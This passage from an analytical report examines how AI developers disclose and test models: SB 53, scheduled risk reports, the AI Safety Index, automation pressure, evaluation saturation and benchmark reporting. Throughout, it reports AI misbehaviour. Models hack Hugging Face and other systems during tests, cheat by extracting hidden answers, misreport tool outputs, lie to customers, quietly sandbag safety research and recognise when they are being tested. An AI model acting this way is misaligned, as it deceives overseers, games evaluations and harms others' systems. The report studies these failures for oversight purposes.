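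Some of these limits were late changes to the bill. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, amendments narrowed certain kinds of critical incident to those that cause actual harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, now considers its failure to cover the OpenAI incident a mistake. OpenAI has asked California for a stronger law. The state has been investigating the incident anyway, and the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in late September.

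SB 53 retains a confidential reporting duty. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it has given the state in writing. The office must restrict access to staff who need the information, and the public cannot obtain the summaries through a records request. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual anonymised report on critical incidents, but the law does not require a similar report on internal use.

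The California Legislature justified the secrecy by finding that such assessments could contain information that threatens public safety. That is a good reason to withhold details of a particular weakness, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that a company has been relying on an unreleased model for months, because an attacker would learn very little from it.

### Reports that appear on a schedule

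The alternative is to publish at regular intervals and cover whatever the company is doing at the time. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues proposed a version of this in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024). They took the idea from social media companies' regular reports on matters such as government requests for data and the removal of posts. Those reports had often been hard to compare because each company chose its own measures, so the researchers wanted AI developers to put the information in one place, follow a standard structure that outsiders had specified, and explain their methods. They used the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index for the content.

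Anthropic's risk reports have a narrower subject but also follow a schedule, with a new one every three to six months. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes the 186-page August 2026 edition. In that edition, Anthropic revealed that it had developed two successors to Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2, and that its staff "heavily used" the more capable Model 2 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Anthropic judged Model 2 a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been in April.

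The report also raised Anthropic's rating of the risk that a model would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Anthropic raised it because three of its models, one of them unreleased, had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The change would have fit awkwardly in a system card, because it resulted from new evidence about several models rather than from a launch.

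Anthropic also addressed the risk that AI could speed up AI development so much that researchers struggle to keep new models safe. It expects this to become a concern if progress becomes twice as fast as it was before AI began to contribute. It concluded that this had not happened, though with less confidence than before. The question concerns the whole company because the speed of its research depends on all the models its staff use and how they use them.

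A made-up example shows the advantages and disadvantages of reporting on a schedule. Suppose a developer starts using Model A internally on 1 March and releases it on 1 September. It uses Model B internally from 1 May but never releases it. On 2 July, it learns that an older product is riskier than it had thought. The table compares reports at release with reports on the last day of every third month, starting in March.

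| What outsiders want to know | Reports at release | Reports every three months |
|---|---|---|
| Model A exists | 1 September, after 184 days | 31 March, after 30 days |
| Model B exists | Never | 30 June, after 60 days |
| The older product is riskier | Not until a new version needs a report | 30 September, after 90 days |
| Test results for Model A as released | 1 September, the same day | 30 September, 29 days late |

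Scheduled reports are better for the first three rows, and release reports are better for the last row, which matters most to buyers. If models enter internal use at random times, reports every six months leave them undisclosed for three months on average and six at worst. A longer interval would make these delays worse.

Scheduled reports can also cover risks that come from combining models, such as the exploits that Trajectory Labs got by using Fable 5.1 with a second model. Two cards that each describe one model could easily omit such a risk. A report on the whole developer is an obvious place to describe it, at least when both models are the developer's own.

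Reports that cover a whole developer give less detail about each model. Anthropic's 186-page report deals with severe risks across several models, so it can't replace the Fable 5.1 card's comparison of harmful answers on the API and on claude.ai. A single rating such as "low" is also difficult for an outsider to check, particularly when the company publishes only a redacted version of the report. A developer that can choose any date within a three-month window could publish just before a launch and leave the new product out until the next edition.

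The two kinds of report complement each other, and Anthropic publishes both. California already requires every large developer to send the state regular summaries of internal risk. It could get something similar for the public without creating a new duty, by asking for redacted versions of those summaries. Anthropic's August report is some evidence that this is feasible, though only for a company willing to publish one.

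### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

Outsiders can also report on developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes out twice a year and grades companies on their safety practices, including what they disclose. The Summer 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing.

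The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew best, using absolute standards and no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six areas into an overall score, where an A is 4.0 and a C is 2.0.

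| Company | Overall score | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | D- |

Anthropic's overall grade was C+, the highest of the nine. The index lists OpenAI's grade as C in its table but C+ in its text. C is more consistent with the table's other scores, which appear to be rounded down.

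The three leaders did better on information sharing than overall, but that grade also reflects companies' political positions. Only some of its ten indicators concern what a company publishes about its models, such as system prompts and descriptions of intended behaviour. Companies also get credit for signing voluntary commitments, supporting regulation, answering the institute's own survey, and endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute also organised.

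The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say and often cannot distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. It keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. The scores are useful for separating the top three companies from the rest, but a gap of 0.01, like the one between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, is too small to be meaningful.

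The specific findings are more informative than the grades. Anthropic and xAI were still the only companies to publish any system prompts, and only Anthropic and OpenAI published a description of how their models should behave. Five companies had a safety framework, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had none. The experts found almost no independent review of companies' safety tests, and noted that developers had paid some outside testers.

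Internal use was another weak point. Only OpenAI disclosed how its external testing related to internal deployment, and it reported that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use by its own staff. The institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before broad use begins. The institute had finished collecting evidence about seven weeks before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

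## How pressure to automate affects which tests are reported

Because most reports come out with the model, the release date is also a deadline for testing. Automation pressure is the push from short release cycles and high costs towards tests that need no human participants or judges. The worry about its effect on reports rests on a chain of four claims:

1. Developers release models more and more often.
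2. Tests that need people take longer and cost more than automated ones.
3. Automated tests finish before the release.
4. Reports therefore fill up with whatever software can score.

If all four are true, cards could grow longer while revealing less about what people can do with a model.

### Five-week versions and six-week trials

Suppose a developer releases a new version every five weeks, and an uplift trial takes six weeks from recruiting participants to grading their work. One team runs the trials back to back, starting each one on the newest version. The automated tests take two days.

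| Trial | Version tested | Weeks | Newest version when the trial ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0–6 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6–12 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 12–18 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 18–24 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 24–30 | 7 |

Every trial describes a version that the developer has already replaced, and version 6 is never tested in a trial, but every version has a full set of automated results on its first day.

A second team could run a trial on every version, but each result would still arrive a week after the next version came out. To have results on release day, the developer would need to start six weeks earlier, on an unfinished snapshot, so the results would be for a slightly different model from the one released.

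### How often new models appear

Anthropic's releases are a useful check on these invented figures. The company released at least eight models, counting each Fable and Mythos pair as one, between 28 May 2026, when it published its card for Claude Opus 4.8, and 9 November, the date of its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Model | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous model in the same line |
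|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | – |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | – |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June | – |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 57 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 84 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 60 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 90 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 69 |

On average, a new model appeared every 24 days, and the longest gap was 42 days (six weeks). A single team running trials of every model would have less time than the team in the example. Within each line, however, 8 to 13 weeks passed between models, which is long enough for a six-week trial.

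There is less evidence that the pace is still increasing. In the winter of 2025–26, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and it has released later Opus models about every eight weeks. Its release cycles are short but have not become much shorter over the past year.

### What tests cost, with and without people

Anthropic described two uplift trials in its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. In one, 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology wrote detailed plans for novel biological work, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. Each had up to 20 hours over three days, or up to 400 hours in total. At an assumed $100 an hour, the participants would cost up to $40,000, and the developer would also have to pay for recruitment and several expert graders. By comparison, Artificial Analysis spent $8,708.20 running Claude Opus 5.5 through the ten automated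 tests in its index.

But automated tests can be expensive too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, reports that bigger tests need ever more computing power. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to exploit serious, undisclosed software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A benchmark with ten of them could therefore cost up to $1 million, not including the cost of running it.

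Hard automated tests also take time to build, even if they run quickly. For Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model did too well for the tasks to provide one, and METR concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks to find a limit through testing alone.

New tests may not stay hard for long. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 10.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026). Its successor, released 90 days later, scored 70.6%. The second and third claims in the chain are therefore mostly right about existing tests, but creating a test hard enough to distinguish the newest models may take months of human work.

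### Claude Opus 4.6: when automated tests stop working

A test is saturated when models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. This had become a serious problem for Anthropic by the time it tested Opus 4.6. The model solved about 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, when it had 30 attempts at each. Anthropic described all its cybersecurity tests as saturated, but it used the word loosely, since the model scored only 66% on one of them, CyberGym.

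Anthropic also found that its automated tests for the most serious biological risks could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. Automated results filled most of its card of more than 200 pages, but its decision about biological risk depended mainly on uplift trials and expert red teaming. This reliance on tests with people is nearly the opposite of what the fourth claim predicts.

In the trial with 20 biologists, the group with the model scored about twice as high as the group without it. However, the graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. In the second trial, PhD-level experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic counted critical failures, out of a possible 18, and compared the results with those of earlier trials:

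| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |

Anthropic acknowledges that the different time limits may explain some of the differences. They could explain the whole ranking, because the groups with more time did better on both measures, so the trials can't show whether Opus 4.6 was more or less helpful than Opus 4.5. The comparison with people who lacked the model is sounder, since both groups in the Opus 4.6 trial had three days.

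Anthropic ran both trials and the red teaming on an earlier snapshot because they took longer. It then used automated tests to check that this snapshot was comparable in ability to the released model. This is a sensible way to keep the results of slow tests usable, but it works only if the automated tests can still detect a difference between the snapshots. Some could, such as the virology questions, on which the model scored 0.483 out of 1. A test on which both snapshots scored near 100% could miss a real difference in ability.

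#### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic had a similar problem when it assessed whether Opus 4.6 could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The model had passed most of the thresholds on the automated tests, so the company relied primarily on surveying 16 technical staff about whether the model could replace such a researcher within three months, given better software around it.

The headline result was that none of the 16 thought so. At first, 11 considered it unlikely, three considered it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the five who had answered positively, partly because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent. It reports that all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

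Those clarifications may well be right, but Anthropic mentions no similar follow-up with the other 11. Checking only the positive answers can lower their number but can't raise it. Staff estimates of how much more productive the model made them also ranged from 30% to 700%. A survey of this size is useful for learning what the model does badly, such as managing its own work for a week, but it is weak evidence for ruling out a dangerous ability. Anthropic called the case "more tenuous than for any previous model".

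#### A model that repaired its own tests

Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". The model could therefore have tampered with its own results to appear safer or less capable. Anthropic considered this unlikely because it found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals of its own, but some of the support for that finding came from the same testing process. The company warned that teams on tight schedules might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

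The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought releasing the model was correct but wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic's process was "breaking down".

#### What later reports add

Tests with people continued after February. Anthropic's April card for Claude Mythos Preview lists expert red teaming and two uplift trials. The September card for Mythos 5.1 lists expert red teaming and the crop disease exercise, which had no control group.

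Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Anthropic supported its conclusion about biological risk partly by comparing the new model with Mythos 5.1. The two models' test results differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the earlier model's weaknesses. On AI research, the company cited internal measures of its pace of development, which did not show a sustained doubling due to AI, and said outside testing was consistent with this. The internal measures may be better evidence than a survey of 16 people, but outsiders cannot repeat them.

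*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the November card's update on alignment risk a "delta", which suggests a short update like the ones OpenAI published for GPT-5. But ten small changes can add up to a large one, so developers should occasionally repeat the full assessment.

Models still help to assess themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of one of the risk assessments. Such a review may catch mistakes if a person also checks the assessment, but it should not count as independent.

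### How much time outside testers get

Some outside testers told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often had to share one rate-limited connection with other testers, so they soon reached its usage limit. Axios does not report how many testers said this or which companies they meant, but published summaries give several actual figures:

| Tester | Model | Access or testing period |
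|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 working days |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Claude Opus 4.6 | One week |
| METR | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 10 business days |
| METR | Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 business days |

Apollo Research received its first snapshot of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, less than two weeks before the release. In preliminary tests, the model often mentioned that it was being evaluated. Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. These would have taken significant time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment.

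When outsiders have only a short time with a model, they can also end up relying more on the developer's own automated tests. For Mythos 5.1, METR ran only a few tests itself. Its main evidence from Anthropic was scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. For Opus 5.5, METR used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit both summaries, although METR approved the final wording.

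Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testing periods are short and access is limited because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. If Chan is right, cheaper or faster tests would not be enough to solve the problem, because a company could still offer fewer days.

### Who evaluates AI's social impacts

Most of the evidence so far concerns one company and a few severe risks. Reuel and colleagues covered many more developers but looked at different subjects. They examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from third parties. They also interviewed 10 people from companies and nonprofits that develop models, for 45 to 90 minutes each.

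The researchers looked for seven topics: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored the detail on each topic, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result without enough explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test properly. Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items and agreed exactly on 85% of them.

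Developers' scores averaged 0.77 and third parties' averaged 2.64. That gap exaggerates the difference in how well the two groups describe the tests they run. A developer that reported nothing on a topic such as privacy received a 0, while third parties seem to have been scored only where the researchers had found a test. For 873 of the 1,302 combinations of model and topic (67%), the release reports contained nothing. For the rest, the study's figures imply an average score of about 1.7. The researchers also accepted only peer-reviewed third-party papers, and reviewers normally expect authors to explain their methods.

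The gap between 1.7 and 2.64 is still large, and the missing topics matter in themselves. A report that omits privacy, for example, can't help a buyer who wants to know whether a model leaks private information. However, the scores measure how much detail a report contains, so a report can score well even if the tests it describes are bad.

#### An uneven decline

Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting had become less detailed over time, especially on bias and environmental costs. The table shows selected quarters.

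| Quarter | Models released | All seven topics | Bias | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2022 | 4 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| July–September 2023 | 12 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| January–March 2024 | 18 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| July–September 2024 | 22 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| April–June 2025 | 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| July–September 2025 | 11 | 0.66 | 1.09 | 0.18 |

The overall score more than doubled in the last quarter, and the score for bias more than tripled. With so few models in each quarter, the average can change a lot depending on which companies released one. The decline within individual companies is better evidence. Meta, for example, reported in detail on bias for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models but only vaguely for the latest release in the study. The researchers saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

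#### The developers' own reasons

The people interviewed gave several reasons for the gaps. One company interviewee said that tests are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". They added that bias was not a priority and that the company played it down because of the political climate. Another interviewee called the environment a "touchy subject" on which companies would rather report nothing than look bad.

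Others pointed to a lack of methods and staff. One interviewee described designing new ways to test social impacts as "incredibly time consuming". This comment comes closest to supporting the chain of claims, but the same developer also wanted automated tools for measuring impact, which would be a way to report on more topics.

### How much automation explains

If automation pressure were the main cause of the gaps, the topics that software can measure easily should have the fewest. The last column of this table is a rough judgement, and the other figures come from Reuel and colleagues.

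| Topic | Release reports with nothing on it | Could software or existing records supply most of the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | Yes, though classifiers make mistakes |
| Financial costs | 54% | Yes |
| Environmental costs | 59% | Yes, if the data centre shares its figures |
| Unequal performance | 65% | Often |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | Partly |
| Privacy | 83% | Partly, but methods are immature |
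| Working conditions | 92% | Partly, from contracts and pay records |

The order fits the theory fairly well. But it also fits the interviewees' explanations, since companies worry that offensive output will damage their reputations and have little to gain from describing their moderators' pay.

The trend does not fit the theory well. Reporting on environmental impact had one of the steepest declines, even though a developer can estimate this impact from its hardware and running time without recruiting anyone. Developers reported it in more detail in 2022, so methods for estimating it already existed. Politics and a lack of commercial reward explain this decline much better than a shortage of time for human tests.

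Pressure to automate is a more plausible explanation for gaps in tests of dangerous abilities, where developers do want the answers but trials with experts are slow. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations with organisations such as METR and Apollo because these mostly covered other subjects, so their study can't show how common the problem is in tests of dangerous abilities. Measuring it would require comparing the human tests that developers planned with those they completed, and outsiders usually can't see the plans.

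### The case for automated tests

Automation lets developers test far more situations than people could. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, for example, one model places another in simulated situations, and a model then scores the transcripts. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that the audit of Opus 5.5 had roughly 2,000 scenarios. Anthropic calls the audit its most comprehensive alignment test, and has extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents.

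The number of test conversations matters most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation in 1,000. Twelve experts who each hold 20 conversations have about a 21% chance of seeing it at least once. The chance that it occurs at least once in 2,000 automated conversations is about 86%, although the scoring model would also have to recognise it.

The audit of Opus 4.6 found that the model sometimes misreported a software tool's answer when that answer was wrong or surprising, a problem few people would have thought to look for. In one case, the tool gave 492 as the answer to a maths problem, but the model claimed it had returned 491, the correct answer. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal workings and concluded that it had probably not set out to deceive, though it seemed to recognise afterwards that its report was misleading.

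Developers can easily repeat automated tests on every snapshot of a model, which would be impractical with a panel of virologists. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran each of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks 15 times to reduce the effect of chance. It also ran its automated biological risk tests on several snapshots and reported the highest scores.

Outside testers also benefit from automation. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reported results from a set of benchmarks on the day the model was released. Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run a simulated vending-machine business, noticed that Opus 4.6 lied to customers about refunds and tried to fix prices with its competitors. The test was meant to measure business ability, and its instructions strongly encouraged the model to maximise profit, but it also revealed conduct that the final bank balance would not have shown.

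### Where automated tests go wrong

#### Mistakes in scoring

An automated score can be wrong because the software accepts a bad answer or rejects a good one. Anthropic had a Claude model review the automated research tests of Opus 4.6, and the review found grading failures, problems with the format of submissions and broken rules. In two parts of one test, Opus 4.6 had used solutions that the instructions explicitly prohibited. Staff had found the same behaviour in Opus 4.5 by reading transcripts. The automated review saved them that work, but the automated score alone had not been enough to reveal the behaviour.

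METR ran into a more serious problem testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR found that the overall result depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating attempts.

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 15 and fails 25. Its score is 75% if nobody notices the cheating, 60% if the testers count it as failure, and 71% if they leave out those 15 tasks. A person can read the transcripts to find out which figure makes sense, but this uses up some of the time that automation saved.

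Safeguards can distort outside tests too. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused some test prompts and that others went to its fallback model. An automated test can therefore finish on time but measure the fallback model instead of Fable 5. Some evaluators also withheld their private questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days.

#### Models that recognise tests

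A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than it would with real users. The UK AI Security Institute's three days with Opus 4.6 included a check on this. The figures appear in Anthropic's card:

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested without a prompt to do so | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks the test out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
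| Recognises a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was better at recognising tests but mentioned them less, so anyone who counted only its remarks would wrongly conclude that it noticed tests less often. Apollo often saw such remarks in its own tests, which suggests that how often the model makes them also depends on the situations a tester uses.

The institute found no sabotage of safety research, but warned that a model might behave differently given a real opportunity. More automated scenarios would not solve this problem if they all looked artificial in the same way. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Tests involving people can also be artificial, but ordinary use, such as a pilot with real customers, is harder for a model to recognise as a test.

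#### Dependence on the tested model

A model that grades its own answers may miss its mistakes, and there is a similar risk when it writes the test scenarios or repairs the testing software. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without disclosing it. Developers should therefore not assume that a model will work as hard on testing itself as on other programming.

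An older model or one from another company would be safer for checking the tests, though models trained on similar data may miss the same errors. Developers could also plant known errors in the testing software and in ordinary code, then measure how many the model finds and repairs. If it repaired 19 of 20 errors in ordinary code but only 12 of 20 in the safety tests, they would have good reason to have people check its work.

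### Ways to protect slow tests

Developers can run automated tests on every version of a model and reserve slower human tests for what automated tests measure poorly, such as how much the model helps a biologist. They then need a release schedule that leaves time for the human tests.

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed minimum testing time | Outside testers can plan their work | Too short for some trials, and it may delay a release |
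| Trials on an earlier snapshot | Results can be ready on release day | The released model may differ |
| Trials reported after release | Testers have time to finish | People already use the model |
| A list of planned tests that were not run | Cheap, and shows readers the gaps | A developer can plan fewer tests |

Requiring a minimum testing time would address the testers' complaint to Axios most directly. The ten business days that METR received could be a starting point, although they would not be enough for a six-week trial. The rule would also have to require a nearly final snapshot and enough access to run the tests. Otherwise, a developer could comply by offering four weeks of access with a very low limit on requests.

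Such a period might still come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during safety testing, so outside testing just before a release would not have prevented this. For such risks, testers would need access while the developer is still training the model.

Reporting after release is already common for some assessments. Anthropic published its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, a few days after the model came out. METR made its observations about an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them at the release 47 days later. In between, METR completed an assessment of AI research at Anthropic that used much more internal information and could take a wider view because it was not tied to the launch of one model.

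Late results can still be useful after the developer replaces the model. In the five-week example, a finding that version 1 greatly helped novices would be a strong warning about version 2, unless the developer had removed the ability or added better safeguards. A finding that version 1 gave little help would be much less reassuring about version 2, which might be more capable. Developers should therefore not delay a test if a bad result would stop the release.

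The list of tests not run would take almost no work to write. In its statement about Opus 4.6, Apollo set a good example by explaining why there was no formal assessment and telling readers not to treat its preliminary tests as evidence either way. Such candour seems to be rare. Reuel and colleagues had a rule for reports that deliberately disclosed the lack of a test on one of the study's seven topics, but they found no such report.

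To prevent developers from planning fewer tests, an outside body could keep a dated copy of the test plan from before testing began. The report could then list every planned test as completed, still running or cancelled, with a reason and, for unfinished tests, a date by which results would appear. If an uplift trial was still running on release day, readers would know that the card was incomplete and when to expect the result.

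## What readers need in order to compare reported results

Even when developers finish a test in time for the release, readers may not be able to compare the score with any other. A buyer might read that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, and that a rival scored 97%. The buyer can conclude that GPT-5 is better at these problems only if both models were given the same test under the same conditions.

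### What "99.4% on MATH" leaves out

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, use GPT-5's score as an example of how much a short label can hide. (Anka Reuel also led the study of social impacts.) They trace the score through five levels:

| Level | Meaning | Entry for this score |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that combines several benchmarks | Artificial Analysis |
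| Benchmark | One set of questions with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path shows that the score covers only part of MATH. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 MATH problems, and the 99.4% apparently applies only to the advanced ones.

Readers need more than a benchmark's name to compare scores. Three organisations report scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% (LLM Stats) to 98.9% (Artificial Analysis). A model that scored 97% would rank above GPT-5 on the first figure and below it on the second. Neither figure can come from a single attempt at each of 500 problems, because such scores rise in steps of 0.2 percentage points. Each must be an average over several runs or settings, or cover a different number of problems.

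The buyer therefore also needs to know how the testers ran the model:

| Condition | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Some testers show the model solved examples first, or tell it to work step by step |
| Settings | "Temperature" controls how random the model's choice of words is, and a limit on tokens can cut off a long solution before the answer |
| Scaffold | A model that can run code may calculate what another has to work out in text |
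| Attempts | Some testers count a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds |
| Snapshot | A newer version under the same product name may score very differently, as GPT-4 did in 2023 |

The number of attempts allowed per problem can be enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose a model always solves 60 of 100 problems, solves another 30 on half of its attempts, and never solves the last 10. It will score 75% on average with one attempt per problem, and about 88% with four attempts if only one has to succeed.

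### What 102,000 public results show

Reuel and colleagues built a website that collects published results and shows readers which details are missing. They chose the details after reviewing 52 papers and interviewing 12 people who run or use evaluations. By 4 June 2026 the site had 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The researchers drew four main figures from it, each of which counts something different:

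| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 96.5% | Combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric that lack at least one basic setting (48,698 of 50,461) |
| 98.2% | Pairs of a model and a benchmark for which only one party reports results (of 49,865) |
| 51.9% | Groups of results for the same model, benchmark and metric in which organisations disagree by more than 5% of the scale (94 of 181) |
| 10.7% | Documentation fields filled in for the median benchmark (3 of 28) |

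The first figure uses a low standard for completeness. For an ordinary test, the basic settings are only the temperature and the token limit. A result with both would count as complete, but nobody could repeat the test without the prompt. For agents, the site also requires the testing software, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits, and no agent result had the last two. However, a setting that is missing from the site may be in the original paper.

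The site had results from both developers and outsiders for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, compared with 16.6% for the outsiders' entries. Some of this gap may come from how the site gets its data. Part of the data comes directly from testing software, which can record settings automatically, while settings can easily be lost when scores are copied from a leaderboard.

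The 98.2% figure means that a second party has hardly ever published a result for the same model on the same benchmark, so readers can rarely check one result against another. It does not mean that developers produced nearly all the results. Outsiders reported 186 of the 213 results for GPT-5, for example. Results that only the developer reports are most common for agents (15.1%) and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

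The disagreement in about half of the groups is striking, but the 181 groups are a tiny part of the collection and may not be typical. The 5% threshold is crude. On a test with 30 questions, changing two answers moves the score by 6.7 points, so chance alone could trigger a warning. The threshold also misses large differences near the top of the scale. Scores of 99.4% and 95% would not trigger a warning, although the lower score means about eight times as many errors.

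Some disagreements may also be false, because software is used to match names that refer to the same thing. When the researchers checked 200 benchmark names, it had handled only 77.4% correctly. Treating two benchmarks as one creates a disagreement, while treating one as two hides that several parties tested the model. One reported disagreement is especially doubtful. Hugging Face gives Llama 3.2 20.9% on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and the testing organisation Arcadia Impact gives it 61.8%. But Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

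The 10.7% median is the least informative of the four figures. Most of the 28 fields come from benchmark descriptions that another program writes automatically, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one. Among the benchmarks used for GPT-5, those with a description had 93% of the fields and the others had 11%. The median is therefore low mostly because the program has not yet described most of the benchmarks, and it is a poor measure of how well their creators documented them.

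Despite these problems, the site gives good evidence that readers usually can't find out how testers got the scores in public collections. By design, it gives no grades. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers might present a complete record as proof of a good test, although a bad test can also have complete documentation.

### Chemical and biological tests in three reports

A buyer who misreads a maths score may waste some money, but a government that misreads a test of biological weapons knowledge could make a much worse mistake. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria cover six subjects:

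- which threat the test is relevant to;
- how the testers built and graded it;
- how they got the model to do its best;
- how the model performed, and how uncertain the result is;
- how people or other models performed;
- how the developer reached its conclusion.

STREAM assesses how a test is reported, not the test itself. Developers may omit details from the report that could help an attacker, as long as they give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

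Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the criteria to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently assessed most of the tests, then all three researchers settled disagreements and invited the companies to object. The three had also helped write STREAM, so they knew the criteria well but were not neutral judges of whether these are the right ones.

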